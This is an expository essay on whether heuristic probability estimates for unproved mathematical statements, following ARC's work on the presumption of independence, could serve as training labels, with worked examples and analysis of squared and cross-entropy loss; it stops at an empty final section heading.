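# Heuristic estimates as training targets for unproved mathematical statements

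## Statements without proofs, and what could label them

Heuristic estimates are numerical best guesses about mathematical statements and quantities that nobody has settled by proof. Mathematicians often make them informally, for instance when they reason from the density of the primes that there should be infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, called for a formal theory of such guesses in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). The presumption of independence is the default guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], meaning that the average of the product equals the product of the averages, when there is no information about how the quantities X and Y are related. A heuristic argument is a chain of deduction that uses this presumption somewhere and that a further argument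 can overturn. The resulting estimates could be used to train a machine-learning model to judge mathematical statements, though the paper does not propose this.

Developers train models of this sort by supervised learning, which requires a collection of statements, each with a target y. The target is the answer they want the model to give. The model reads a statement and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, which the developers treat as a probability that the statement is true. A loss function then computes a penalty for the mismatch between p and y. A common loss function is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For a true statement, with y = 1, the penalty is about 0.01 if the model outputs 0.99 and about 4.6 if it outputs 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average penalty over all the examples.

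In mathematics the obvious source of y is a proof checker, an efficient program that takes a statement φ and a purported proof π and returns "proved", "disproved" or "no verdict". A proof label is a target of 1 if φ is proved and 0 if it is disproved. "No verdict" means only that π was not a valid proof of φ or of its negation. φ could still be true or false, so the loss function has no target.

If developers discarded the unlabelled statements, the model would train only on the part of mathematics where proofs turn up, which is unrepresentative. Christiano and colleagues point out that mathematicians steer away from areas without the kind of structure that makes proof possible. Their example is the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a very simple function. One could imagine a rich field, related to number theory, that studies similar statements, but none exists, partly because people have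 made so little progress in proving them. Labelling every unproved statement false would be worse, since the negation of an open statement is also open and both would get a 0.

### Three kinds of unlabelled statement

Some open statements may still have a proof. Mathematicians widely believe that π is a normal number, which means roughly that every digit appears in it equally often, but nobody has proved it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* retells the mathematician Timothy Gowers's explanation for this confidence: there is no sign of any reason for π to favour some digits, least of all one that would not show in the first million digits. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) also argues that such probability judgments refer less to whether a statement is true than to whether a reason for it is likely to exist. If he is right,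 a label copied from expert opinion would need interpreting before being used as a probability of truth.

Getting a proof label can take a long time. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers, and the statement remained unresolved for 219 years until Noam Elkies disproved it in 1988. The difficulty was in finding a counterexample, since any computer can instantly check the smallest one, 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

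A second group of statements can be decided in principle, but deciding them would take too much computation. Take a Boolean circuit, a fixed sequence of gates such as AND, OR and XOR that turns n input bits into one output bit, and ask how often it outputs 1 on random inputs. Any claim about this frequency, such as that it exceeds one half, can be proved or disproved by running the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs and counting the 1s. This takes eight runs for three input bits, but 2²⁵⁶, or around 10⁷⁷, for 256 input bits, which no computer will finish. Some circuits have a structure that permits a much shorter proof, but this isn't guaranteed. Random sampling gives a usable estimate for many circuits, but not for those that output 1 extremely rarely. Christiano and colleagues hold that a reasonable heuristic theory should do better than brute force here. If a circuit outputs 1 on every input and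 the only way to argue for this is to check every input, they would consider that a failure of the theory.

Other statements cannot be proved from a given system of axioms. ZFC is the standard system for set theory, and most of mathematics can rest on it. Con(ZFC) is the statement that no proof from the ZFC axioms ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC) unless ZFC is inconsistent. Con(ZFC) becomes provable if we add the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists (a set bigger than any union or power set of smaller sets), because the enlarged system can construct a model in which all the ZFC axioms hold. Whether a statement can be labeled by proof therefore depends on the choice of axioms, and someone who doubts the extra axiom has no reason to accept a label that relies on it.

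The checker returns the same "no verdict" for all three kinds of statement, and the normality of π may turn out to be unprovable, like Con(ZFC). On the website Edge, Freeman Dyson proposed that reversing the decimal digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that this is true but unprovable. He had no proof that it is unprovable. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many mundane statements have no proof, and no proof that they have no proof. A developer who waits for proof labels therefore cannot tell which statements are worth waiting for.

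### From proof checker to heuristic estimator

The heuristic estimator is ARC's counterpart to the proof checker. It is an efficient program that takes a statement φ and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a number between 0 and 1, a best estimate of the probability that φ is true given those arguments. If the set is empty, it returns a default value. A heuristic label is a training target set to such an estimate. The loss function above works unchanged with these labels because its formula is defined for values such as y = 0.3 as well as for 0 and 1.

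A proof checker needs only one valid proof to settle a statement, but a heuristic argument always remains open to revision. If Alice has a reason to think φ true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator has to combine the two, which is why Christiano and colleagues define it on a set of arguments.

They also extend the definition from statements to quantities. For any formal expression X that defines a real number, the estimator returns Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which they describe as a "subjective expected value" of X. The probability of a statement φ is a special case, the expectation of the quantity 1_φ, which equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

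In a later research update, ARC illustrates the idea by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If we then supply one argument, a computation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The same reasoning works for a truth value. The statement "the sixth decimal digit of √101 is even" starts with a heuristic label of 0.5, and the same computation changes it to 0.

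That last step replaces the statement's heuristic label with a proof label, since the computation amounts to a disproof. Both labels would lie on one scale if the estimator had two of the properties that Christiano and colleagues want. These are linearity (the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates) and respect for proofs (for any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a corresponding argument that, once supplied, keeps the estimate of X at or above 0). A proof of φ is also a proof that 1_φ − 1 ≥ 0, so by linearity the estimate of 1_φ must be at least 1. A trivial proof that 1 − 1_φ ≥ 0 keeps the estimate from exceeding 1. Given both arguments, the estimator therefore returns exactly 1 for a proved statement and, by the same reasoning, 0 for a disproved one. A developer could then mix proof labels and heuristic labels in one training set.

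However, returning a sensible number is harder than returning just any number. Christiano and colleagues construct a deliberately bad estimator whose arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds and whose output is the midpoint of the best bounds so far. For a truth value that nobody has settled, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the output is 0.5. Labelling every unsettled statement 0.5, as a developer might do at first, gives inconsistent probabilities. Suppose two statements A and B are too complicated for anyone to prove anything about them or about how they relate. Exactly one of four combinations holds (both true, only A, only B, neither), so the four probabilities should add up to 1. The midpoint rule gives each combination 0.5, for a total of 2, whereas a good estimator would give each 0.25.

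Another bad estimator fails in the opposite direction, giving almost every statement that begins "for all" a default probability of 0, even if it is a theorem. This happens because the estimator multiplies probabilities across every "and" and treats "for all x" as one enormous "and". To raise the estimate, somebody has to supply an argument for why the statement's instances should hold. ARC's update states that a heuristic estimator, like a proof checker, does not look for arguments itself. Producing heuristic labels in bulk therefore requires both an estimator and a source of arguments.

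Such arguments seem plentiful, at least in number theory. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in the field, which had 105 pages at the time, and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75% of the conjectures. They think a specialist could do so for more than 90%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously because there is no formal standard for what counts as an argument. Without one, the judges' biases could affect the count, and nobody can say how often an equally persuasive argument exists for a false conclusion.

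Heuristic estimators do not yet have a satisfactory formal standard. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have and know of no estimator that has them all. They believe that any fully precise estimator now available that covers a wide range of arguments would also accept spurious ones. ARC's update describes a later attempt to add the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, which did not produce a satisfactory formal version. So a developer who wanted heuristic labels today would have to get them from people making informal arguments or from crude algorithms for narrow domains such as circuits.

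### ARC's own aim

Christiano and colleagues write that the estimates "need not be calibrated". An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 90% of the statements to which it assigns 0.9 are true. ARC's definition allows an estimator that assigns 0.9 to a thousand statements when only half of them are true. Christiano and colleagues do expect coherence, meaning that estimates of related quantities fit together as expectations do. That is a reasonable place to start for their purpose, but it leaves a serious gap for someone choosing training targets, because a model trained on perfectly coherent labels can still learn the wrong frequencies.

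The paper comes closest to discussing the training of mathematical judgment in footnote 13, where the authors remark that a network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true may eventually become a good heuristic estimator. They add that their goal is to understand what such a network learns, not the process of learning. Training on heuristic labels would reverse the order in the footnote, because the estimates would be the training targets instead of a possible result of training. Nothing in the footnote implies that this reversed procedure works.

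According to the same footnote, ARC is mainly interested in using heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks. An appendix names two applications: estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests, and telling whether a model makes a prediction for the expected reason or for some other one. ARC's work has continued in this direction. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a turn towards the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output better than random sampling can. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's returning executive director set out its plan to explain a network's behaviour on its training data, predict from the explanation how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss function.

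An estimate does enter training, in a different role, in an approach that one ARC researcher, speaking for himself, describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The approach is to estimate the probability that a model fails catastrophically and "then optimize the model against that estimate". Training lowers this probability, which is a fact about the model being trained. A heuristic label for the normality of π would instead be a fixed target about something outside the model, and training would move the model's output towards it.

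Using heuristic estimates to label mathematical statements therefore raises two further questions. The first is whether a model trained on them learns to judge unproved statements usefully. The second is what the model loses when its targets are estimates instead of truth values.

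## How an estimate is computed and revised

Computing a heuristic estimate usually means breaking a statement into parts whose probabilities are known and multiplying those probabilities as if the parts were independent. The estimate changes when someone finds a relationship between the parts. Number theorists worked this way long before ARC. The closest precedent that Christiano and colleagues know of is a 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture, in which the mathematician Terence Tao stated the practice as two rules. His basic heuristic is to treat events as independent if they have "no obvious reason to be strongly correlated". His advanced heuristic, for events with a known correlation, is to condition on whatever causes the correlation and then treat the events as independent. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that can apply both rules unchanged, because Tao's version relies on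 a mathematician to judge which reasons are obvious.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate the number of twin prime pairs (x, x + 2) with x up to a large number N by using the prime number theorem. It implies that a random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same goes for x + 2. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but the presumption of independence gives a guess of 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln²N, which means about N/ln²N pairs. This number grows without limit as N increases. If we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, infinitely many of them occur with probability 1. The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs, therefore gets a heuristic label of 1.

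However, x and x + 2 are related through their divisors. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two independent numbers would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only if x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This has probability 1/3, which is three quarters of 4/9. Each larger prime p contributes a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which is 15/16 for p = 5, 35/36 for p = 7, and closer to 1 for each prime after that. The product of all these factors is about 1.32, written as 2C₂, where C₂ ≈ 0.660 is the twin prime constant. The revised estimate is therefore 2C₂N/ln²N, about 30% higher than before. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture seems to fit the data, but nobody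 has proved it.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which they call chance and defeasibility. Chance is the uncertainty that remains if we take the independence assumptions as given. Between 10,000 and 10,100, each number has about a 1 in 85 chance of starting a twin prime pair, so the uncorrected estimate is 1.2 pairs, and finding none or three would not be surprising. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs occurred independently at the uncorrected rate, the probability of four or more would be about 3%. At the corrected rate, it rises to about 7%, so the neglected relationship explains part of the surprise.

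The estimate is defeasible because someone may discover a relationship that violates its independence assumptions, and none of the probabilities in the calculation measure that possibility. For example, the same steps applied to pairs (x, x + 1) would also predict N/ln²N prime pairs and, with probability 1, infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. A heuristic label of 1 means that the statement is certain if the independence assumptions hold. It doesn't measure how likely they are to hold, so twin primes get the same label that consecutive primes would get if we overlooked parity.

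### Fourth powers

Fermat proved that the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The equation is a useful test because we can estimate the probability of a solution without using the proof, then compare the estimate with the true value of 0. Christiano and colleagues do this with a standard argument, a version of which appeared in a 1971 paper by Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam.

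For a fixed a and any positive whole number b up to a, a⁴ + b⁴ is greater than a⁴ and at most 2a⁴. That range contains a⁴ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form a⁴ + b⁴, one for each b, and about 0.19a (rounded down) are fourth powers c⁴, because c can run from a + 1 to about 1.19a. If the two properties are independent, a random number in the range has both with probability a/a⁴ × 0.19a/a⁴. Across all a⁴ numbers, the chance that at least one has both is roughly 0.19a/a³. This chance is zero for a below 6, since the range then contains no fourth power. It is 1/216, or about 0.5%, for a = 6 and shrinks quickly from there. Combining the chances for all values of a, treated as independent, gives a 2.8% probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution.

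The simplest way to revise this figure is to check a case. The only fourth power in the range for a = 6 is 7⁴ = 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves 1,105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴. Removing the 0.5% for a = 6 lowers the estimate to 2.3%.

Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so the chances of a solution for different values of a are correlated. If any solution exists, then in the smallest one a and b have no common factor, so it is enough to count pairs without a common factor. These make up 6/π², or about 61%, of all pairs, and counting only them lowers the estimate to 1.4%.

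Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, where fourth powers lie closer together, but the calculation so far is based on an even spread. The uneven spread makes a coincidence about 18% more likely, which raises the estimate to 1.7%.

The last revision uses remainders after division by 5. A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. If a is not a multiple of 5, a⁴ + b⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 or, more often, 2, so it is a fourth power only 4/5 as often as the previous estimate implies. If a is a multiple of 5, b cannot be one too, so a⁴ + b⁴ and c⁴ must both leave a remainder of 1, which makes a match four times as likely. In a sixth of the remaining cases, a is a multiple of 5, so the overall factor is 5/6 × 4/5 + 1/6 × 4 = 4/3, and the estimate rises to 2.2%.

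Both upward revisions rest on valid arguments, but they moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues do not expect even an ideal estimator to improve with every argument. Checking more cases soon outweighs the other corrections, because large values of a contribute so little. After a modest number of checks, the probability that there is no solution reaches 99.99%. This figure accounts only for solutions that would occur by chance, and for cubes the same method assigns a probability of 1 to a solution existing, although none does.

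### Why "for all" statements start at 0

"There is no solution for any a" covers infinitely many cases, so its probability is the product of (1 − pₐ) over all a, where pₐ is the estimated chance of a solution for that a. This product can be above 0 only if the sum of the pₐ is finite, which it is here because pₐ shrinks roughly as fast as 0.19/a².

Without any arguments, an estimator has no basis for making the chance of failure shrink as n grows. If it gives every instance of a statement a probability of 0.99, the first thousand instances all hold with a probability of only 0.004%, and all infinitely many hold with probability 0. The crude estimator described earlier therefore assigns 0 to almost every "for all n" statement and 1 to the opposite claim, that an exception exists.

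Without any arguments, the theorem that n² + n is even for all n gets an estimate of 0, because each instance is treated as a coin toss. Adding the observation that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive numbers is always even, raises the probability of each instance to 1, and with it the probability of the theorem.

A heuristic argument can put the estimate for a claim close to 1 without proving it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a complicated function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number without any apparent pattern, and consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin tosses, the claim fails at N = 101 only if at most one of 101 tosses comes up heads, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. The chance of failure falls exponentially as N grows, so the estimate is almost exactly 1. They think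 that if f has no structure, the claim is true but has no proof. Statements like this would be the best case for heuristic labels, since no proof will ever provide a label.

The consistency of ZFC is harder to handle. If each possible proof has some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, the estimate for Con(ZFC) is 0. Christiano and colleagues sketch two ways of arguing that ZFC is plausibly consistent, but they think it is too early to judge whether either would work.

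### A circuit with a shared input

We can easily see the effect of assuming independence in a small Boolean circuit, because we can find the right answer by counting. Each input bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If a gate's two independent inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq and an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, which has probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

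Christiano and colleagues apply these rules to a circuit with three input bits that ends in an XOR gate. This gate receives the outputs of two AND gates, which share an input. The following circuit fits that description and gives the same numbers:

A = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

B = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

Output = A XOR B

The rules give 3/4 for each OR, 1/2 for z₁ XOR z₃, and 3/8 for each of A and B. The estimate for the output is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But running the circuit on all eight inputs produces a 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true value is 2/8, or 16/64.

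The values for A and B are correct, since each is 1 on three of the eight inputs. The error arises at the last gate. Whenever z₁ XOR z₃ is 0, A and B are both 0, so they agree more often than independent gates would. Under Tao's advanced heuristic, we condition on this shared input. Half the time it is 1, and A and B then equal the two ORs. If the ORs are independent, they differ with probability 3/8, and the estimate drops to 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, which is too low. But the ORs are also related, because when z₁ and z₃ are different, the ORs differ exactly when z₂ is 0, which happens half the time. This gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 16/64, the true value.

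In other circuits, gate-by-gate independence seems to be enough. For example, it gives an estimate of the probability that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output, produces all zeros. Under the independence rules, essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Since there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues remark that an argument that shifted such an estimate by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. The statement that some input produces all zeros is either true or false, but 0.63 may be the best heuristic label anyone can give it.

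### Automating the corrections

In these examples, a person had to notice each relationship and work out its effect. Christiano and colleagues automate working out the effect for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply real numbers. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the goal is to estimate the average output. Their algorithms go through the circuit one gate at a time and calculate summary statistics for each node from those of earlier nodes.

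Mean propagation stores only an estimated mean μ for each node. At a sum gate it adds the two means, which introduces no error. At a product gate xₖ = xᵢxⱼ it multiplies them:

μₖ = μᵢμⱼ

This applies the presumption of independence to every pair of nodes. It fails when a circuit multiplies an input z by itself, because it estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, while the true mean is 1.

Covariance propagation also stores a covariance σᵢⱼ = E[xᵢxⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ] for every pair of nodes, including each node's variance σᵢᵢ. The mean of a product is now

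μₖ = μᵢμⱼ + σᵢⱼ

which is exact if the stored numbers are. Later gates may also need the covariance between the product and any other node xₗ:

σₖₗ = σᵢₗμⱼ + μᵢσⱼₗ

This formula can be wrong because the true covariance also depends on a three-way interaction among the nodes, which the algorithm has not stored. The algorithm treats the nodes as jointly normal, in which case there is no such interaction. Christiano and colleagues justify this choice by pointing out that the normal distribution has the maximum entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, meaning that it adds the least information to them.

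Cumulant propagation extends the idea to larger groups. The joint cumulant κ of a group of variables is the part of their average product that smaller groups do not account for. For one variable it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

If one part of a group is independent of the rest, the group's cumulant is 0. The new default guess is therefore that any cumulant the algorithm has not tracked is 0. At a product gate, for any list S of other nodes, the rule is

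κ(xᵢxⱼ, S) = κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, S) + the sum of κ(xᵢ, S₁)κ(xⱼ, S₂) over all ways of dividing S into two lists S₁ and S₂

When S is empty, this rule is the covariance method's rule for the mean. When S contains one node, it is that method's covariance rule plus the three-way term that the method lacks.

The average of z⁶, which is 15, shows how the methods differ. Suppose a circuit computes z², multiplies it by itself to get z⁴, and multiplies that by z². Mean propagation gives 0. Covariance propagation correctly gives z² a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and z⁴ a mean of 1 × 1 + 2 = 3. It then estimates the covariance of z⁴ and z² as 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so its estimate for z⁶ is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7. The missing 8 is κ(z², z², z²), which the normal assumption sets to 0. Cumulant propagation includes this term and gives exactly 15 if it tracks groups of up to four nodes.

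Tracking more cumulants takes more computation, since a circuit with m nodes already has around m² covariances. In the sparse version of the algorithm, an argument is a list of groups of nodes whose cumulants are worth tracking, and the algorithm treats all other cumulants as 0. To combine two people's arguments, it merges their lists. Christiano and colleagues say that tracking higher cumulants improves their estimates in practice, though they report no experiments. They also concede that one can easily construct circuits where covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all.

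### Six properties and an impossible value

Christiano and colleagues want a good estimator Ẽ to have the following properties, whatever arguments it has received:

- **Constant expectations:** the estimate of a constant c is c.
- **Linearity:** Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any constants a and b.
- **Respect for proofs:** once supplied, a proof that X ≥ 0 keeps the estimate of X from being negative.
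- **Independence of irrelevant arguments:** an argument that has nothing to do with X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- **Invariance to repetition and rearrangement:** repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence:** if no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

By their account, cumulant propagation has all of these except respect for proofs. A square can never be negative, and this is trivial to prove, but the algorithm sometimes returns a negative estimate for one. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the algorithm has tracked Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 and Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z), which it sets to 0. Then

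E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

X and Z cannot have a covariance of 0, because both are so closely tied to Y that their covariance has to be at least 0.62.

Estimated covariances can imply an impossible probability. Let X, Y and Z stand for three mathematical statements, each with a value of 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y, 0.9 for Y and Z, and 0 for X and Z. A covariance of 0.9 means that two statements have the same truth value with probability 0.95. The probability that Y differs from both X and Z is the average of (1 − XY − YZ + XZ)/4, which is (1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0)/4 = −0.2.

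This value cannot serve as a label. With a label of 0, the loss given earlier cannot fall below 0, which it approaches as the model's output p approaches 0. With a label of −0.2, the loss becomes 0.2 log p − 1.2 log(1 − p), which falls without limit as p approaches 0. Training could always reduce the loss further by moving p closer to 0, and a few such labels could outweigh many valid ones.

Clipping the estimate, which means replacing any negative value with 0, makes the labels inconsistent. The same method gives a probability of 0.25 that Y differs only from X, 0.25 that it differs only from Z, and 0.7 that it differs from neither. Together with the −0.2 for differing from both, these add up to 1, as linearity requires, but after clipping they add up to 1.2. In addition, "Y differs from X" has a label of 0.05, while the stronger claim "Y differs from X but not from Z" has a label of 0.25.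 A model trained on both labels would learn that adding this condition makes the statement five times as likely.

Christiano and colleagues also object that clipping discards all the information behind the estimate and returns a value at the very edge of what is possible. For this example, they prefer to fill in the missing covariance with the maximum-entropy guess, Cov(X, Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This changes the estimates from −1.2 to 0.42 and from −0.2 to 0.0025, and it guarantees that no square gets a negative estimate. But with larger groups of variables, a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist, and where one does, they know of no way to avoid negative estimates without an exponential increase in computation.

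Some impossible values may be unavoidable. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, presents an efficient estimator for Boolean circuits that has linearity and respect for proofs. He also shows that no efficient estimator can have both properties and always stay between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. That equality would mean, roughly, that a computer could efficiently decide whether any given circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, which few complexity theorists believe. A developer can still bring any single estimate into range with a trivial proof, as described earlier, but the result rules out an efficient estimator with both properties that stays in range for every circuit without such proofs.

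As of October 2026, no published estimator appears to have all six properties, and nobody could yet prove that an estimator has them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) still describes the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm, and notes that the presumption of independence and the independence of irrelevant arguments have no formal statement. ARC's more recent estimators are specialised. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) adapts cumulant propagation to neural networks with random weights, and does not present it as a way to judge mathematical statements in general.

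## What a learner acquires when estimates replace truth values

A model trained on heuristic labels learns the average label among statements it cannot tell apart, whereas one trained on truth values learns the fraction of those statements that are true. Using heuristic labels makes the model worse only where these two numbers differ. A model can therefore learn well from labels that are badly wrong on individual statements, and poorly from labels that look sensible. Deriving this takes a few lines of standard algebra, but it also requires defining what probability means for a statement that is simply true or false.

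### Probabilities for questions that already have an answer

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) describes a bet on a number plate. A car with the number 7614829 drives past, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Numbers of that size are prime with probability about 1/ln 7614829, or 6.3%. Mental arithmetic shows that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The bet is profitable on average if the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1 in 11, so it is worth taking, although it loses in this case because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

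The 24% is the frequency of primes among numbers of that size that pass the same three checks. It does not describe that number alone, which was composite all along. Somebody who accepted the bet on every such plate would make a good profit.

We can describe training a model in the same way. A developer draws statements at random from some distribution. Each statement has a truth value Y, which is 1 or 0, a heuristic label G, and features x, which are everything about the statement that the learner can use. Y is fixed for each statement, but many statements share the same features x, and E[Y | x] is the fraction of those statements that are true.

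The features must contain less information than the full text, since the digits of 7614829 already determine whether it is prime. The learner lacks the computing power to work out the answer. To account for this limit, Kosoy defines an optimal polynomial-time estimator as an efficient program whose average squared error, over a given distribution of questions, is at most negligibly worse than that of any other efficient program. Where such an estimator exists, any other optimal estimator gives nearly the same answers on average, so the probabilities are well defined. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. If half of all cases are certain to turn out 1 and the other half 0, but no efficient observer can tell them apart, the best feasible prediction is 1/2 for every case.

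Kosoy is less sure that a probability makes sense for "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody can say in advance how long it would take to settle a bet on it. The derivations below require only that every statement in the distribution has a truth value. Measuring the loss in practice is harder, because someone has to find out those truth values.

### The cost under squared loss

Consider all the statements with the same features x. Let p = E[Y | x] be the fraction that are true and g = E[G | x] their average label. The model has to give all of them the same output, f. Its squared loss (Y − f)² then has the average

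E[(Y − f)² | x] = p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The model cannot reduce the term p(1 − p), because it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. The other term is zero when f = p, so a learner trained on truth values learns to predict E[Y | x].

With G in place of Y, the average loss is Var(G | x) + (g − f)², where Var(G | x) is the variance of the labels among these statements. The learner now ends up at f = g, and its squared error on the truth is p(1 − p) + (p − g)². Averaging over all x gives the extra error that comes from the substitution:

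cost = E[(E[Y − G | x])²]

The inner average, E[Y − G | x], is the systematic error, the part of a label's error that is predictable from the features. Errors with opposite signs on similar-looking statements cancel in this average and do no harm, however large they are. The formula assumes that the learner sees enough labels to find g and that training reaches the minimum.

Suppose the learner can distinguish two equally common classes of statement, one in which 90% of the statements are true and one in which 10% are. An estimator that labels every statement 0.5 is right on average, since half of all the statements are true. But a learner trained on its labels outputs 0.5 for every statement and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A learner trained on truth values outputs 0.9 for the first class and 0.1 for the second, and its mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in each. The difference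 of 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the estimator's systematic error in each class.

Suppose an estimator assigns a 1 to a random 90% of the statements in the class where 90% are true, and to a random 10% in the other class, with 0s for the rest. Its labels are wrong for 18% of the statements, yet a learner whose only input is the class outputs 0.9 and 0.1, just as it would if trained on the truth values.

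How much of an error is systematic depends on the learner. Suppose a crude estimator labels "n is prime" with 1/ln n, which is about 0.063 for numbers around 7.6 million. For a learner that sees only the size of n, these labels add no systematic error. A learner that also sees the last digit could have learned from truth values that only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 can be prime at this size, and that the truth rate among them is about 0.158. Training on the labels keeps its output at 0.063 for every digit, so its squared error is 0.059 instead of 0.053. A more capable model therefore loses more accuracy from the same labels, though it does no worse than the simpler model.

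### Labels of exactly 0 or 1

Cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss introduced earlier, leads to the same outputs. With heuristic labels, its average is −[g log f + (1 − g) log(1 − f)], which is smallest at f = g. Neyman gives the general reason. For both losses, the penalty for reporting one value when another is correct is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from a convex function. For any convex function, the average of a varying target minimises the expected distance to it.

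What changes is the size of the cost. For statements with the same features it is now

p log(p/g) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − g))

With truth rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and labels of 0.5, this comes to 0.37, which raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.69.

The extra loss under cross-entropy has no upper limit, whereas squared loss never exceeds 1 for a single statement. If every statement in a class is labeled 0 and some of them are true, then g is 0 while p is not, and log(p/g) is infinite. The crude estimator that assigns 0 to almost every "for all" statement would have this effect. Suppose 10% of the "for all" statements in the distribution are true. Under squared loss, labels of 0 add 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss. Under cross-entropy, they add about 1.06 once training has pushed the model's output down to one in a million, and another 0.23 for every further factor of ten. A single wrong label of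 0 or 1 also makes the extra loss unbounded if the learner can tell that statement from all others. If it can't, less extreme labels on similar statements keep g away from 0 and 1.

Neyman points out that the logarithmic score is useful when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because its harsh penalty makes forecasters think carefully before assigning an extremely low one. Training on heuristic labels removes this safeguard, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The model is not penalised for copying an overconfident label, and the error shows up only when someone tests the model on statements with known answers.

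A developer could replace labels of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the loss on any one statement to about 4.6. This is a crude allowance for defeasibility. The twin prime conjecture's label of 1 is a probability calculated under independence assumptions, and changing it to 0.99 adds a 1% probability that those assumptions mislead. The right allowance is the fraction of statements labeled 1 that are false, which the estimator does not supply.

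### How many proofs a heuristic label is worth

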